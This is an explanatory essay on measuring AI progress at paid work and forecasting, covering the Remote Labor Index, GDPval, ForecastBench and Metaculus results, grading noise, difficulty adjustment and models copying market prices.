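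The people who grade the projects have proved hard to replace. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human acceptance rate on four earlier models, 3.3%. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If the Center had switched to this AI judge, progress from the earlier models to Opus 4.8 would have looked about twice as fast in log-odds. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so its errors would have distorted the rate much more than the order. Such errors can happen in projects like a bathroom redesign, for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

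The index can't provide a rate comparable with coding's either. A time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, would be meaningless here, as it was for questions about videos. The Center for AI Safety found that success doesn't fall as projects get longer. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they need only minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours.

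The remaining reference point is the freelancer's own work. Comparing AI with it shows that AI is well below professional standard, but a single human reference point can't define a unit for measuring progress. A second competent freelancer might not always match the first, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

### Professionals comparing professionals' work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different picture of the level. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created its 1,320 tasks from their own work. The tasks take an expert 7 hours on average and produce documents such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled AI and human work, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

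The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Because ties count as wins, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for the model it released in April 2026. OpenAI's models gained about 37 points, or 1.9 log-odds units, a year over nearly two years. Patwardhan and colleagues described the earlier part of this trend as roughly linear.

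GDPval's design avoids some of the usual problems. Graders compare the AI's work with a fixed human deliverable, so if they become stricter in general, it affects both equally. The scores are also far from the floor. But the blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Set-up also affects the scores. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and look at the finished pages raised its win rate by 5 points.

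Grading errors may now be limiting how much scores can rise. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If their mistakes were random and equally likely on every task, each grader would pick the better deliverable about 82% of the time, so a model that was better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons. Graders probably agree more when one deliverable is much better, and ties add to the score, so the true ceiling should be higher. Still, the small rise from GPT-5.4's 83.0% to GPT-5.5's 84.9% could reflect grading errors as much as slower progress.

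### GDPval beside machine-scored benchmarks

OpenAI publishes GDPval scores together with results on benchmarks that a computer can score. The table follows the same three models from December 2025 to April 2026, using figures from the GPT-5.5 announcement and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Points gained | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 70.9% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 14.0 | 0.84 |
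| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop) | 47.3% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 31.4 | 1.42 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 65.8% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 18.6 | 1.03 |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 46.3% | 54.6% | 55.6% | 9.3 | 0.37 |

GDPval scores rose faster than scores on one machine-scored benchmark and more slowly than scores on the other two. The four benchmarks have no common scale, so their rates of improvement can't be compared directly. Set-up also affects the machine-scored results. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when OpenAI kept screenshots at their original resolution. The figures show no sign that judged work is falling behind, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

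GDPval does support a conclusion about level, even without a common unit. On its tasks, the best models went from slightly below experienced professionals to clearly above them within a few months of the first results. However, these tasks are unusually tidy. The prompt supplies all the context, and models get one attempt per task, which OpenAI acknowledges leaves out work that improves over several drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to work out the context themselves.

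A model's measured performance at paid work can depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but completes only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, though both use a professional's work as the reference. The gap of 4.4 log-odds units is larger than GPT-5.5's entire lead over GPT-4o on GDPval. Both benchmarks need human judges, so difficulty of verification can't explain the gap. Index projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks and rely much more on 3D modelling, video and audio. Mazeika and colleagues also traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work, which fits Greenblatt's view that self-checking matters most.

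Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both benchmarks rise, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do whole jobs.

### Slow to check, but exact

Forecasts are hard to verify only because the answer comes late, whereas experts may never agree about research taste or graphic design. The delay limits training less than it may seem to, because developers can ask a model about events that have already happened but came after its training data ends, and score the answers immediately. Fast progress in forecasting would therefore be weak evidence about progress on work where people dispute the result.

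An exact outcome is also a noisy measure of skill. A forecast of 90% can be excellent even if the event doesn't happen, so an evaluator needs many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

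*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding questions about future events. It compared models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. On an early leaderboard (ForecastBench, 2025), the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's had 0.121, both better (lower) than any model's.

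### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench's human forecasts date from July 2024, while each new model answers new questions, so a model could improve its raw score just by getting an easier set. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the correction that ForecastBench adopted in October 2025. The correction subtracts each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score, estimating difficulty differently for two kinds of question.

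Dataset questions come from statistics such as share prices and inflation. For these, the method fits

$$b_{iq} = s_i + g_q + e_{iq}$$

where $s_i$ is how inaccurate forecaster $i$ generally is, $g_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, and $e_{iq}$ is what remains. Forecasters who answered questions from several rounds link the rounds together, much as shared questions link school tests. Market questions come from prediction platforms, and their difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own forecast. Someone who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 therefore beats someone who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05.

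GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so comparing them depends entirely on models that came in between. Published scores can also change without any new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 on the benchmark's current 0-to-100 scale. The conversion to that scale uses the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen by 37%. In a trend line drawn through scores published on different dates, such shifts would look like changes in skill.

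### The date of parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year, and extended the line to the superforecasters' score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, repeated the projection in March 2026, both with the Brier score and with the new scale, the Brier Index, which is $(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100\%$:

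| Projection | Best AI | Superforecasters | Date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Brier score | 0.101 | 0.081 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.103 | 0.086 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 67.9% | 70.6% | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

Changing the scale alone moved the projected date by two months. Both projected dates were slightly too late. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

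This doesn't prove that the estimated rate was right. "Indistinguishable" is a standard easier to meet than equality, since wide intervals can overlap before the scores are equal. The systems also differed in kind, as the October leader was GPT-4.5 with a simple prompt, while Cassi's system splits up each question, searches for news and combines several models.

The human baseline is weak too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and had little chance to update their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

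### Copying the market

A model can do well on market questions by repeating the market price, which ForecastBench includes in many of its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were exact copies.

Copying the market price affects the rate of improvement as well as the level. The best models' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when the prompt included the price and by 0.036, more than twice as fast, when it didn't. Using only the first figure would understate how quickly models were improving at forecasting on their own, because older models already got most of the available accuracy from the price.

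Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the price shown would have scored 70.9 on the market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much models contribute on top of the price. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, their contribution stayed near zero and did not grow. The superforecasters' contribution was at least ten times as large, though that figure comes from a single round. The lack of growth would support the rate hypothesis for the part of forecasting that needs original judgement, but a liquid market leaves so little room for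 improvement that real progress could be hard to see.

### Fresh human forecasts each season

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having professional forecasters answer new questions alongside AI bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means equal and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

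| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from zero, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Near-parity is more believable with these results than with ForecastBench's extrapolation alone. But the results are a poor basis for estimating a rate of improvement. An analyst in mid-2025 would have concluded that AI was falling further behind, and a year later that it was catching up very quickly. The questions change every season, and the team of bots can also change because it consists of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer 2026.

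ForecastBench has scores for both the public and superforecasters, the two human groups needed for a common unit of progress. The early gap between them was 0.025 Brier points, so an improvement of 0.016 a year covers about two-thirds of that gap. This calculation is rough because it combines raw and adjusted scores. To compare the figure with coding, we would need novice and expert results on a coding benchmark over the same months, and would have to assume that expertise makes about as much difference in both fields. None of the machine-scored results that OpenAI published alongside GDPval includes both novice and expert scores.

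### Forecasts that nobody can score

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as the top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but reports that experts still think it is worse than superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on traditional ones.

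Conditional forecasts are harder to verify, and waiting doesn't solve the problem. If the condition never comes true, there is no outcome to score. If it does, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The Institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.
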